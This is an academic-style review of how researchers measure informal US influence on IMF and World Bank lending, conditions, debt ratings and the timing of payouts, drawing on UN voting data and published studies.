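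Researchers can estimate positions from behavior that other governments have less reason to pay for than votes. Baturo and colleagues collected 7,314 speeches that governments gave between 1970 and 2014 in the UN General Debate, the annual opening session. The speeches are not tied to any decision, and diplomats told the researchers that governments speak more freely there than they vote. A computer program can place each country between two reference speeches, such as the American and the Russian, according to the words it uses. Governments also choose their words strategically, though. President Obama's language on Iran softened between 2012 and 2013, while the two governments were holding secret talks. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* uses the sponsorship of resolutions instead of votes.

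### Which score to use

An agreement share or S-score is adequate for comparing countries within a single year, because every country faces the same agenda. Scott's pi is better when the size of the score matters as well as the order of the countries, because its zero has a clearer meaning. None of these measures works well for tracking countries over time. Studies that cover several years, including nearly all of those on the IMF and World Bank, should use the distance between ideal points and add year effects, so that movements by the United States do not distort the result.

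Studies of developing countries that include data from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s should check whether adding the North–South dimension changes their results. If the decision being studied concerns a single field, such as arms control, estimates from resolutions on that field are likely to work better than a general score. The State Department's list is a useful second measure for testing whether the United States rewards support on issues it cares about, but some of that support probably results from lobbying.

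A voting score should not be the only measure of a country's importance to a powerful member. A study that tests Stone's theory should also include at least one direct measure of importance, such as aid or military ties, and let the effect of importance vary with how badly the borrower needs help. It should also include scores for voting alignment with the other large members. If those scores predict loans as well as the American score does, the evidence suggests that the IMF favors friends of its largest shareholders, and the favoritism can't be attributed to the United States alone.

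As with interaction terms, researchers should choose their main score before they see the results, because Copelovitch and Powers show how much the results depend on that choice. If a second score gives a different result, the reason may be informative. For example, scores based on treaties and scores based on votes give different results for IMF programs at least partly because they measure different things. But a finding that holds for only one of several plausible scores is weak evidence of influence if there is no reason to prefer that score.

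## Comparing who gets loans, how much and on what terms

To find out whether countries close to the dominant member get better treatment, researchers have to compare alignment scores with lending outcomes. They have closely studied whether a country gets a loan, how much it gets, which conditions come with the money, and how the staff rate the country. Each outcome needs its own benchmark, because the facts that justify a loan don't determine how large the loan or how strict its conditions should be.

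### Whether a country gets a loan

The IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign money, so the benchmark starts with measures of that shortage. *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (Thacker, 1999) covers 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994. For each country and year, the outcome is 1 if the country received one of the IMF's two standard types of loan and 0 if it did not. The benchmark includes the balance of payments (roughly, money flowing into the country minus money flowing out), foreign debt, interest payments, income per person, and whether the IMF had canceled an earlier program. Thacker also included US exports to the country and US investment in it, in case American companies influenced the lending.

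Thacker measured alignment with the United States using the 10 to 15 General Assembly votes a year that the State Department considered most important, and counted an abstention or absence as half an agreement. Most earlier writers had argued that friends of the United States get more loans, but some cases did not fit. Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia, which had communist governments but had distanced themselves from the Soviet Union, were among the IMF's top fifteen borrowers between 1952 and 1984, while Czechoslovakia and Poland, which had remained more faithful to it, received nothing. Thacker therefore tested the effect of moving toward the United States separately from the effect of being close to it.

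He found that movement had a clear effect. If a country switched one vote in ten to the American side, its odds of a loan the next year rose by about a third. Closeness had the expected sign but was not statistically significant once he allowed for the time since a country's last loan. The table shows his estimates for a country that is average in every other respect.

| Agreement with the US two years before | Agreement one year before | Chance of a loan |
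|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| 0% | 25% | 12.1% |
| 0% | 50% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 75% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 14.7% |

A country that went from never agreeing with the United States to agreeing half the time had a better chance of getting a loan than one that agreed on everything in both years. But shifts that large are rare. The standard deviation of the yearly shifts was about 16 percentage points, and for a country that started at 50 percent agreement, an increase of that size would raise the chance from 9.9 to about 14 percent.

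When Thacker split his data at 1990, closeness became significant in the later years. He concluded that after the Cold War the United States began to reward loyal friends as well as new ones. A simpler explanation is that the IMF may have favored countries in those years according to their most recent votes. Movement is the latest agreement score minus the one before it, so if closeness and movement have equal effects, the earlier score cancels out and only the latest one counts. For 1990 to 1994, his estimates of the two effects were 3.1 and 4.3, with standard errors of about 1.5, so they could easily be equal. For 1985 to 1989, the estimates were 0.6 and 3.6, which fits a reward for movement better.

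Countries may have changed their UN votes while they were becoming democratic and opening their markets, and the IMF may have been rewarding those reforms rather than the votes. When Thacker added measures of democracy, budget deficits and openness to trade, the effect of movement in UN voting remained, but these measures were available for only about 60 percent of his cases.

A harder problem is that Thacker's zeros include both countries that the IMF turned down and countries that never applied. Suppose country A has a 50 percent chance of applying and, if it applies, a 20 percent chance of approval. Country B has a 20 percent chance of applying and, if it applies, a 50 percent chance of approval. Each has a 10 percent chance of getting a loan, although the IMF treats B much better than A. If governments that move toward the United States also become more willing to ask the IMF for help,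 a regression like Thacker's will show favoritism even if the IMF treats all applicants alike.

In his 2008 study of the IMF, Stone used monthly data from 1990 to 2002 to estimate two equations, one for a government's wish to borrow and one for the IMF's willingness to lend. A program starts only when both are high enough. Since researchers see only the programs that start, they need variables that affect only one side. Stone assumed that a recent election affects a government's wish to borrow but not the IMF's willingness to lend. He also assumed that gaps in a country's reported statistics affect only the IMF's willingness to lend, because they suggest the government is too weak to carry out a program.

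Governments were 42 percent more likely to apply to the IMF in the year after an election, when voters could not punish them for some time. The IMF was 39 percent more likely to approve applications from countries that received US aid. Aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference, and neither did voting with the United States at the UN.

Stone's method depends on its assumptions, including that US aid can affect the IMF's decision but not the government's decision to apply. If American officials also encourage the governments they support to apply, some of the 39 percent reflects more applications rather than more favorable treatment by the IMF. Stone also reported that early versions of the model gave unstable results until he included a few variables that strongly affected one side's decision.

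A list of refused applications would help but would be incomplete. Thacker notes that IMF staff know the board's preferences and avoid submitting loans it would probably veto. A country that learns informally that it has no chance may never apply, in which case influence would have kept it off the list.

### How much a country gets

A benchmark for loan size has to predict an amount. In *World Bank Independence*, Fleck and Kilby (2005) studied World Bank lending to 110 countries from 1968 to 2002. They measured each country's share of the money the Bank paid out each year, so a year of heavy lending does not look like generosity to any particular country.

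They first model why the Bank would favor American friends when the United States cannot outvote the other members. The donor's power in the model comes from its control of the budget. Suppose a donor funds an agency that serves two equally needy countries, X and Y. The donor would ideally give X $20 million and Y $60 million, while the agency wants a large budget and an even split. If the donor and the agency do not bargain, the agency will split any budget in half, and the donor's best choice is to provide $80 million, or $40 million for each country.

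But both sides can do better if the agency offers to favor Y in return for a budget of $98 million, with $32 million for X and $66 million for Y. The donor is then much closer to its ideal. The agency no longer has an even split, but it has $18 million more to spend, and X loses only $8 million. An agency that cares about both size and balance may well accept that trade. In the model, the bias grows with the strength of the donor's preference and with its bargaining power, which is greater, for example, when the Bank's arm for the poorest countries asks donors for new money, as it does every three years.

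To test this, Fleck and Kilby needed to know how the Bank would divide its money without American pressure. Their benchmark includes each country's population, income, growth, trade and private financial flows, as well as the aid it received from Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Earlier research had found that these five donors gave aid in a more humanitarian way than the United States, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, and they have little power over the Bank's lending. If the Bank lends to the countries they help, it is probably responding to the same needs. But most of the five are also American allies. If their aid favored some of the same friendly governments, the benchmark would include part of the American influence, and the estimate of that influence would be too low.

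Fleck and Kilby measured American interests with US trade, private financial flows and US aid instead of UN votes. The average country received about 1.1 percent of the Bank's lending. A country whose share of US exports was one standard deviation above average (3.9 percent instead of 1.0) could expect about 1.7 percent, and one whose US aid was one standard deviation above average could expect only 1.2 percent. Increasing exports, aid and private flows from the United States together by one standard deviation each raised the expected share by about half, from 1.13 to 1.76 percent. By comparison, a one standard deviation increase in population nearly tripled a country's share.

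The results vary widely between presidential terms. Countries favored in US aid received more from the Bank under Nixon and Ford in 1973–76 and under Carter, but less in Reagan's second term. The link was positive again in Clinton's first term, though it was small and depended on a few extreme cases. US exports had a significant positive link to Bank lending in seven of the ten terms, and the largest trading partners drove several of these results. Five measures of American interest over ten terms give 50 estimates, a few of which would be significant by chance. Fleck and Kilby found at least fifteen significant estimates, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it may explain some of the changes from one president to the next.

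The negative result under Reagan shows why aid is a difficult measure of alignment. A government may ask the Bank to add to its own aid, which makes the link between that aid and Bank lending positive. It may also send money through the Bank to avoid openly supporting a regime, or give a friendly government so much directly that it needs less from the Bank, and either would make the link negative. Influence can therefore produce a positive, negative or zero coefficient, and a researcher who expects only a positive one will miss some of it.

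Fleck and Kilby compare lending and exports in the same year, so their exports result may reflect loans causing exports, as when a borrower spends part of a World Bank loan on American machinery. They control for each country's purchases from the whole world, which removes general increases in imports but not a particular preference for American goods. The breakdown by president is also inexact, because the Bank pays out many loans over several years. Some of the money that reached borrowers under Carter came from loans that the Bank approved under Ford.

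A great power may influence the size of loans without influencing who gets them. Fleck and Kilby cite a study of the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, in which Andersen and colleagues linked voting with the United States at the UN to larger credits but not to a better chance of getting one. Looking only at approvals would have missed this link.

### What conditions come with the money

Thacker could not study loan terms because the IMF kept most of them confidential. Stone had access to the IMF's own records of conditions for programs in 96 countries from 1992 to 2002, which sort conditions into nineteen categories, such as limits on government borrowing, targets for foreign reserves, and privatization. He counted the categories that the IMF would check at each review, and the average was about six. The count measures how many policy areas a program covers, not how painful the conditions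 are, so a program with one drastic budget cut scores lower than one with three minor reforms in different categories.

His benchmark included income, debt, the type of government, and the two probabilities from his model of applications and approvals. He let the effect of US aid vary with the strength of the borrower's institutions and with its vulnerability, which he measured by its dependence on trade, the cost of servicing its debt, and the share of its debt due within a year.

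Among highly vulnerable countries with strong institutions, an increase of one standard deviation in US aid was associated with about a third fewer categories of loan conditions. Among countries with low vulnerability and weak institutions, it was associated with about 20 percent more, though this result is less certain because few programs fell into the low-vulnerability group. The reduction appeared only in countries at least as vulnerable as the average borrower, meaning that debt service took up at least 18 percent of their export income, at least 10 percent of their debt was short-term, and trade equaled at least two-thirds of their national income. Among countries that received no US aid, vulnerability made no difference to conditions.

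This conditional pattern is strong evidence for Stone's theory, which predicts it. But Stone measures a country's importance by US aid, which can also help the country through a crisis, so an IMF economist might reasonably ask less of a borrower that receives it. Voting with the United States at the UN had no significant effect on conditions, which fits the view that Washington uses its influence to help countries it needs, regardless of their views.

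For years the World Bank published no comparable data, so researchers assumed that its conditions followed the same pattern. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, obtained records of the conditions on the Bank's general budget loans from 2005 to 2018. These loans make up about a quarter of the Bank's lending, and borrowing governments can spend the money as they choose. The conditions are actions that a borrower must take before the board approves the loan, such as passing a law or publishing its accounts. The Bank almost never waives them, so lenient treatment would take the form of a shorter list of conditions rather than lax enforcement later.

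Clark and Dolan measured alignment by the distance between ideal points and included country effects. When a country was further from the United States than usual, each standard deviation of distance went with about 5 percent more conditions, or half a condition on a loan with ten, spread over about 10 percent more policy areas. Between the closest and the most distant positions in the data, the difference was about 30 percent more conditions and 60 percent more policy areas. Frequent words in the conditions for countries close to the United States included "published" and "management", while those for other countries included "law" and "budget". This suggests that friendly countries more often had to produce documents and others more often had to change policy.

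The finding is more reliable for the number of policy areas than for the number of conditions. Many poor countries do not report all the economic data that the benchmark needs, so Clark and Dolan filled the gaps with statistical estimates. When they dropped the incomplete cases instead, they lost more than 40 percent of the data, and distance no longer predicted the number of conditions, only the number of policy areas. The same happened when they added year effects. They argue that year effects are unnecessary because the average number of conditions changed little, apart from a fall after 2012 that they account for separately. But without year effects, a change in the American position looks like movement by almost every borrower.

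They did not use a two-decision model like Stone's in their main analysis. They quote his later warning that the results of such models depend on their assumptions and often change with small alterations. They tried two other corrections for the fact that only some countries receive these loans, and their findings held.

In the study of IMF conditions, US aid predicted lighter conditions and UN votes did not, while the World Bank study found the reverse. The studies cover different years and types of loan, so the difference may be a coincidence. It may also reflect two kinds of influence, with the United States stepping in at the IMF for countries it needs and World Bank staff going easier on countries that share the US outlook.

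### Traded favors or anticipation

Clark and Dolan tested whether American preferences reach the World Bank's conditions through trades, in which a borrower promises its support at the UN and American officials ask the Bank for easier terms. If so, elected members of the Security Council should get easier terms, because they have more to offer. Clark and Dolan cite earlier research in which such members received 30 percent fewer IMF conditions, but they found no reduction at the World Bank.

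This could mean that governments save their favors for the IMF, whose conditions are harsher and can threaten a government's survival. Clark and Dolan checked this with the 60 percent of World Bank loans whose borrowers had no IMF program at the time, and so had no reason to save favors. Council members still received no easier terms. The test is not conclusive, because Council members account for only about 10 percent of the loans, which makes a small advantage hard to detect.

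They also interviewed people who had worked at the Bank or represented governments there. A senior official who had represented the United States on the boards of both lenders remembered ambassadors making contact about IMF agreements, but no country asking for easier conditions at the World Bank. Bank staff also recalled no requests to weaken conditions. People who received such requests may prefer not to say so, but the interviews are consistent with the figures.

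Clark and Dolan therefore favor the other explanation, that the Bank's staff anticipate what Washington wants. They suggest that staff may be thinking of their careers, since the Bank depends heavily on American money, especially when its arm for the poorest countries seeks new contributions. Staff may also be responding to Congress, which a former American representative told them disapproves of budget loans, with Republicans worried about waste and Democrats about weak safeguards. Staff can address both concerns by adding conditions for the countries that Washington distrusts.

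Staff may also share the American view of the world without thinking about it. They work in Washington, usually under an American head, and meet US officials regularly. If they trust governments with similar views more, they will ask less of those governments.

The officials Clark and Dolan interviewed doubted that anyone would deliberately remove a condition for a preferred borrower, but they thought it plausible that staff would hurry the borrower's loan. A loan prepared quickly has room for fewer reforms. If this is how preferred borrowers get easier terms, nobody decides to be lenient, and a search of the Bank's correspondence for improper instructions would find nothing.

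Clark and Dolan infer anticipation, rather than observing it directly, from a link with UN votes, the lack of a Security Council effect, and interviews they conducted after seeing the statistical results. They offer two explanations. If staff are afraid of losing American money, a more secure budget would reduce the bias. It would change little if staff sincerely hold American views, and the other members would then have to look at how the Bank recruits. Clark and Dolan argue that the two explanations reinforce each other and cannot be separated using the figures.

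The size and spread of a bias offer a clue to its cause. A large effect that appears only when an important borrower is in trouble, as in Stone's study, suggests that someone intervened. A small effect across hundreds of ordinary loans, as in Clark and Dolan's, is more likely to come from staff habits, since no embassy would lobby over half a condition. This is not proof, because staff can also anticipate a powerful member's wishes in a crisis.

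### How the staff rate a country

Before lending, staff make technical judgments that can matter as much as the terms. The most important for poor countries is the debt sustainability analysis, a joint IMF and World Bank forecast of whether a government can keep paying its debts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the test is whether the government can pay without policy changes that would destabilize the country. Laskaridis and Zha (2025) explain in *Are debt sustainability frameworks compatible with climate and nature action?* that the results help decide whether a low-income country receives grants or loans and affect how risky the country looks to private lenders.

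In October 2025, researchers reported on 1,013 of these analyses for low-income countries from 2005 to 2024, comparing them with the state of each country's economy. Countries aligned with the United States tended to receive better risk ratings, more positive wording and more optimistic debt forecasts than their economies justified. Countries aligned with China tended to receive worse ratings and more pessimistic forecasts.

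The newest evidence of influence comes from debt forecasts, which look purely technical. Forecasts are easier to check for bias than loan decisions because they can later be compared with what happened. Suppose staff predict that two countries will each owe 50 percent of national income in five years, and both end up owing 60 percent. Both forecasts were 10 points too low, so the errors give no sign of favoritism. But if forecasts are repeatedly 10 points too low for countries friendly to the United States and 3 points too low for others, the 7-point difference needs explaining, because the comparison removes any optimism common to all the forecasts.

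Such a difference could have causes other than politics. The Finance for Development Lab's *Decomposing forecast errors in LIC-DSAs, 2013-2024* found that forecasts made during recessions were too optimistic about both debt and growth, and that forecasts for countries dependent on commodity exports had notable errors. Analyses linked to IMF programs predicted debt better but often got deficits wrong. If countries friendly to the United States differ from others in any of these ways, those differences explain part of the gap. Countries close to China may also owe it money on unpublished terms, in which case a careful forecaster would be right to be pessimistic.

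A good rating may also not always be a favor. The World Bank gives grants to the poor countries at greatest risk of failing to repay and lends to those at lower risk. A government with an optimistic rating may therefore lose grants, although it will find it easier to borrow from private investors. Before calling a rating favorable, a researcher has to ask what the government wanted from it.

Development banks also rate countries on the quality of their policies and institutions. World Bank staff score each poor borrower against a fixed list of criteria, and the scores are part of the formula that divides money among the poorest countries. These ratings could be an easy target for pressure, since a slightly higher score would bring a country more money and few outsiders would notice it. Clark and Dolan cite research by Kilby and Michaelowa that found political patterns in the Bank's performance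 ratings.

Some work on country ratings reaches the more hopeful conclusion that formal rules can shield staff from political pressure. Staff who have to justify each score against written criteria can point to those criteria when an embassy calls. Colleagues who score other countries by the same standards will notice an unexplained exception, and a formula for allocating the money removes the chance to adjust the amounts afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment follows similar reasoning in its recommendations for debt analyses, which propose separating economic analysis from political judgment more clearly and adopting set procedures for applying judgment.

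Rules can also move the influence somewhere less visible. If a formula turns debt forecasts into a risk rating, staff who want to help a favored country can change the forecasts. To look for this, a researcher would test separately whether alignment predicts the forecasts, the rating the formula produces, and any adjustments staff make to that rating. If alignment predicts only the adjustments, the formula works and the bias comes from staff discretion. If alignment also predicts the forecasts, a stricter formula will not help, because the bias is in its inputs.

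### Earmarked funding

All the outcomes so far concern the countries that receive money. Earmarked funding, which donors restrict to purposes they choose, is an indicator on the donor's side. Members contribute to an organization's core budget without such restrictions, and its governing board decides how to spend it. With earmarked money, the donor has already made the main decision, and the organization can only accept the money or turn it down.

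A member's informal influence can be measured by the share of spending it directs through earmarking. A hypothetical organization spends $1,000 million a year, of which $600 million is core money and $400 million is earmarked. The dominant member has 16 percent of the votes and provides $240 million of the earmarked money, so it alone decides the purpose of 24 percent of all spending before any vote takes place.

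A researcher can then compare where the two kinds of money go. Suppose the board spends 10 percent of the core budget, or $60 million, in countries that are close allies of the dominant member. The dominant member directs 50 percent of its earmarked money, or $120 million, to the same countries. If all the other donors' earmarked money goes elsewhere, the allies receive $180 million, or 18 percent of all spending, compared with 10 percent of the core budget. The core budget is the benchmark because it shows what the members chose together.

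The benchmark fails if the dominant member has informal influence over the core budget. The 10 percent may already be higher than the members would have chosen freely, and the gap between 10 and 50 percent would then understate the bias. The board may also react to the earmarks. If it would have spent 20 percent of the core budget on these countries but cut this to 10 percent because the allies were already receiving earmarked money, the allies gained $60 million from the arrangement rather than $120 million. Records from before and after a large earmarked contribution would help to show whether the board made such a cut.

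A high share of earmarked money suggests domination more strongly when one member provides most of it and the money follows that member's own foreign policy. The share alone is not a sign of domination, since small donors earmark too, often because their parliaments want to know what a contribution paid for. Their earmarked money may even reduce the dominant member's control if it funds work that member would have blocked.

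A low share of earmarked funding doesn't rule out influence either. In Fleck and Kilby's model, the donor places no restrictions on its money but offers a larger budget to an agency that favors the countries the donor prefers, and the agency decides how to allocate the money. A member that can do this has little need for earmarks, so researchers should also examine how much an organization depends on one member's core contributions and what that member says it wants as the next round of pledges approaches.

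## Checking whether decisions speed up or slow down to suit a powerful member

A powerful member can also benefit from the timing of an organization's actions. The boards of the IMF and the World Bank vote on whether to approve a loan, but managers and staff control much of the pace before and after the vote. They schedule visits to the borrower, review its paperwork and judge whether it has done enough to receive the next payment. They have a lot of room to change the pace of World Bank investment projects, which pay for things like roads and schools. According to *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Kersting and Kilby 2014), the average project took 36 months after approval to pay out 25 percent of its money.

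Favoritism in timing is easy to hide, because a delay can usually be explained innocently, for example by a missing document, and haste can look like efficiency. Either can matter a great deal to a government that is short of money or facing an election. Dates are easier to study than judgments, because a staff rating may already reflect a favor, while the date of a payment is a matter of record. The main difficulty is that borrowers also affect the pace. A ministry that submits its invoices late is paid late, whatever its government's ties to powerful members.

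### Turning dates into a test

The researcher starts by listing the dated stages of a decision and noting who controls the time between them. For a World Bank project, the stages include the first proposal, the board's approval, each payment and the final evaluation. For an IMF program, they include the agreement between staff and government, the board's approval, each review and payment, and the start and end of any suspension.

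The researcher estimates the normal interval between two stages from past cases and uses it as the benchmark. Suppose a lender usually makes its first payment 120 days after approval if the country has borrowed before, and 180 days after approval if it has not. A payment after 150 days is then 30 days late for a repeat borrower and 30 days early for a first-time borrower.

Leaving out unfinished cases makes the average wait look too short. Suppose eight of ten loans paid out after an average of 5 months, and the other two have paid nothing after 12 months. Without those two, the average wait is 5 months. Treating them as if they paid out today gives 6.4 months, which is still too low. Statisticians therefore often use duration models, which estimate the chance that a wait ends this month, given that it has lasted until now. The two unpaid loans then add 24 months of waiting without a payment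 to the estimate. If the chance is a constant 10 percent a month, the average wait is 10 months. At 20 percent, it is 5 months.

Finally, the researcher tests whether departures from the normal interval coincide with dates that matter to the dominant member, such as an election that it wants a friendly government to win. The equation is:

interval = *b*₁ × date + *b*₂ × alignment + *b*₃ × (date × alignment) + controls + country effect + error

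The coefficient *b*₁ captures any tendency for all governments to push harder for their money before an election, and *b*₂ captures any difference in pace that arises because friendly governments have efficient ministries. Informal influence should appear in *b*₃, which measures whether the date changes the pace differently for friends and for others.

### Payments after the board has voted

*An Empirical Assessment of Informal Influence in the World Bank* (Kilby 2013) uses the fact that the World Bank's board approves loans but has no formal part in paying them out. If countries friendly to the United States get money faster from loans the board has already approved, American votes on the board can't be the reason.

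He measured friendship by concessions, meaning how much more often a country votes with the United States on the UN votes that the State Department lists as important than on other votes. A country that agrees 60 percent of the time on important votes and 45 percent on the rest has a concession score of 15 points. The reasoning is that ordinary votes show what a government thinks, so extra agreement on issues Washington cares about suggests the government is giving something up.

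The data cover countries with active World Bank loans from 1984 to 2007. The controls include the size, age and mix of each country's loans, its income, population and level of democracy, and whether it was at war. Countries that made larger concessions were more likely to receive a payment the next year, and the payments they received were larger. The estimates imply that a 10-point higher concession score was associated with payments about 5 percent larger. Kersting and Kilby repeated the analysis and found the effect mainly in years when the US president's party did not control all of Congress (*Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, 2016).

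The result for the amount paid is more convincing than the result for whether a country was paid at all, because only the first includes country effects. Even so, a government that moves closer to the United States may also have appointed ministers who handle paperwork better. The method points to influence at the Asian Development Bank, but applying it to the Inter-American Development Bank produced no convincing evidence that loans consistently paid out faster to countries important to the United States. This difference is some reassurance that the method isn't simply detecting efficient governments.

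Kilby also studied how long staff spend preparing a project before the board sees it. Devpolicy's *The political economy of project preparation* (2013) summarizes the results. The quality of a borrower's institutions had little effect on preparation time, and neither voting with the other G7 countries nor trading with the United States shortened it. Kilby concluded that the United States was using the Bank to reward friends and punish enemies.

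### Whether missed conditions delay the money

The World Bank paid out its structural adjustment loans in installments, each of which was supposed to depend on reforms such as cutting a budget deficit or devaluing a currency. It often paid even when governments had not carried out the reforms. Critics blamed the staff, whose careers depended on lending. Kilby (2009), in *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, tested whether US pressure was part of the explanation.

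Ideally, he would have compared the planned date of each installment with the actual one. The Bank did not publish the necessary records, so he derived an indirect test. If a country meets all its conditions, it should receive everything it was due. If it misses them, the amount should fall by a proportion that depends on how badly it missed and on whether it is a friend of the United States:

log(payments) = log(planned payments) + *a* × slippage + *c* × (slippage × friend)

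Slippage is the gap between what the country promised and what it did. The coefficient *a* should be negative, because missed conditions reduce payments, and *c* should be positive if friends are punished less. If friends face no enforcement, *a* and *c* add up to zero.

Kilby used inflation as a sign of slippage, because government overspending tends to cause it. He also used changes in the official exchange rate, treating devaluation as a sign of less slippage because it was often one of the conditions. A country counted as a friend in any year after it had agreed with the United States more on important UN votes than on all votes. The data cover 97 countries from 1984 to 2005.

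Among countries that were not friends, payments were about 7 percent lower when inflation was 10 percentage points higher. Among friends, the difference was about 0.1 percent. A 10 percent rise in the price of the dollar went with payments about 1.3 percent higher for non-friends and practically unchanged for friends. In both cases *a* and *c* almost exactly cancel out, as they would if the Bank enforced its conditions only on countries that had made no concessions.

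However, Kilby classified the government as a friend in 87 percent of the 1,098 country-years, which leaves only about 140 to show what normal enforcement looks like. With so many governments counted as friends, the measure may partly reflect which votes the State Department chose to list. The payments also include money for ordinary projects, which does not depend on inflation targets. That makes the estimates less precise, but it doesn't explain why inflation should matter for one group and not the other.

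### Payments before elections

An election in a borrowing country gives the dominant member a reason to care about when money is paid out. Extra money in the months before the vote helps the government in office, while the same money a year later may help its successor. Kersting and Kilby studied 5,367 World Bank investment projects that the board approved between 1984 and 2010. For each, they counted the months until the Bank had paid out 25 percent of the loan.

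They then calculated what share of those months fell in the year before a competitive election for the country's leader. An election counted as competitive if the law allowed more than one party, opposition was possible and voters had a choice of candidates. The data include 316 such elections in 89 countries. Like Thacker, they measured alignment by agreement with the United States on important UN votes.

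The table shows the predicted number of months until the Bank had paid out 25 percent. The low and high values of alignment are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Borrower's alignment with the US | No election approaching | Election approaching | Effect of the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.6 | 41.9 | 2.3 months slower |
| High | 32.7 | 30.4 | 2.3 months faster |

These figures come from the three-coefficient equation above. In projects that overlapped with a period before an election, that period made up 29 percent of the wait on average. The estimated effect of the election, in months, is therefore:

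effect = 0.29 × (20.24 − 45.98 × alignment)

The effect is a delay of 2.3 months at an alignment of 0.27 and a speedup of 2.3 months at 0.61. It is zero at 0.44, the average alignment in the data.

Aligned countries received money about 7 months sooner even when no election was near, but that could be because their governments were more efficient. Efficiency is less able to explain why the gap widened before elections. Governments may also push harder for payments before an election, but unfriendly governments have the same incentive, and their payments slowed down.

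The way Kersting and Kilby measured alignment could exaggerate the result. They averaged each country's alignment over the months until the project reached 25 percent, so a slower project's average includes later months. Because agreement with the United States at the UN fell over these decades, slow projects could appear to go with low alignment for that reason alone. About 15 percent of the projects never reached 25 percent or had not done so by the end of the data. Without them, the election effect is about a third smaller but still statistically significant.

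A second analysis avoids the averaging problem by using monthly data on each project, with more than 400,000 observations. Expected payments again rose before elections in aligned countries and fell in others. The difference was statistically significant only for the cases with the highest and lowest alignment, about half of the total.

Kersting and Kilby also tested cases where the theory predicts no effect. Elections without real competition had no significant effect on payments, as expected if the purpose is to influence the result, but the data contain only 13 such elections, too few to detect an effect of ordinary size. Development policy loans, which go straight into the government's budget, also showed no election effect. The Bank pays out about 80 percent of such a loan within a year, so there is little left to speed up later. Governments can move elections to suit the arrival of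 money, but dropping the 80 of 316 elections that did not take place on schedule hardly changed the findings.

The checks are less helpful in showing who was responsible. Voting with the G7 countries as a group also predicted faster payments before elections, so the United States may not have acted alone. Donors' own aid could also explain the faster payments. Kersting and Kilby cite research by Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, who found that donors increase this aid to friendly governments before elections. If a government uses it to pay its share of a World Bank project, the project will advance faster without any favor from the Bank. The United States would then be influencing the election but not the Bank.

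### How long the IMF suspends a program

When a country misses its targets, IMF payments normally stop automatically until the two sides agree on a way to resume. The board must approve the resumption, and it can ease the conditions first. Political pressure should therefore affect how long a suspension lasts more than whether it begins. Because the IMF decides the start and end of suspensions differently, Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, studied them separately, using monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000.

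Two explanations for weak enforcement make opposite predictions about important borrowers. If IMF staff are lenient because they like to lend, enforcement should be strictest in the countries that large members are watching. If large members interfere, enforcement should be weakest there.

Stone used a duration model with controls for economic policy and domestic politics. Falling reserves made suspensions more likely, as the rules would imply. Ties to large members predicted how long a suspension lasted, as the table shows, but the economic indicators that the IMF uses to judge compliance did not.

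| Tie to a large member | Best estimate | Range or minimum at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid in Africa instead of least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Member of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees | About 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Member of the Commonwealth | About 12 months shorter | 2 weeks to 2 years shorter |
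| Closest to France in UN votes instead of furthest | Not given | More than 7 months shorter |

The estimate for US aid depends heavily on Egypt, which received around $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, when the average for Africa was $32 million. A more typical difference in aid, of one standard deviation, shortened suspensions by from under 1 month to 3.5 months. French and British aid had no such effect, and neither did voting with the United States at the UN.

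Members of the CFA zone and the Commonwealth might have had shorter suspensions because these bodies encourage good policies. Stone objects that in that case their programs should also have run longer before a suspension, and they didn't. His estimates of the time before a suspension are imprecise, though, so the objection weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Stone found that countries receiving no US aid kept their IMF programs in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did at the height of American support. He argues that a government that expects a short suspension has less reason to keep its promises. A researcher who only counted suspensions would have found more of them among America's friends, and might have concluded that the IMF was especially strict with those countries.

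Stone had to infer the dates of suspensions from payment records and other publications, and he filled gaps in the economic data with statistical estimates. If the missing data hid policy improvements, some resumptions that look political were ordinary responses to those improvements. But those errors would have to be concentrated among countries close to the United States or France to produce the pattern he found.

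### Seats on the Security Council as a clock

Elections and suspensions depend partly on what happens inside the borrowing country, but the two-year terms of elected UN Security Council members follow a calendar that no lender controls, and a member can't serve two terms in a row. The dates when a country's vote gains and loses its special value are therefore known in advance, while its income, its history and the quality of its ministries hardly change in between. If aid or loans rise and fall with the term, those characteristics are unlikely to be the reason.

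Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* that US aid to a country rose by 59 percent when it joined the Council, and that aid from UN agencies rose by 8 percent. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when votes mattered more, and it disappeared after the term ended.

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland published two studies in 2009 that extended the test to the World Bank and the IMF. Using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, they found that the World Bank approved more projects for countries serving on the UN Security Council, although the loans were no larger. Elected Council members were also more likely to take part in an IMF program, based on data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Kersting and Kilby note that both patterns faded when the terms ended.

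World Bank evaluations show the same timing in more detail. Staff responsible for a project rate it when it ends, and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group later checks a sample and gives its own ratings. Kilby and Michaelowa examined 1,500 of these projects. Projects in countries that held a Council seat when the evaluators issued their rating scored about 0.2 points higher on a six-point scale than the staff's rating would predict. Holding a seat when the board approved the project or when staff rated it made no difference. A good government would have had an advantage on all three dates, so the pattern suggests that the seat itself raised the rating. The effect is small, equivalent to about one project in five moving up one grade.

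Countries don't join the Council at random, so these studies fall short of a natural experiment. Regional groups put forward candidates and the General Assembly elects them, often after years of campaigning. Dreher, Vreeland and two co-authors examined 180 elections from 1970 to 2005 in *The determinants of election to the United Nations Security Council* (2014). They found that the results reflect a compromise between giving populous countries more turns and giving every country a turn. Involvement in a war made election less likely.

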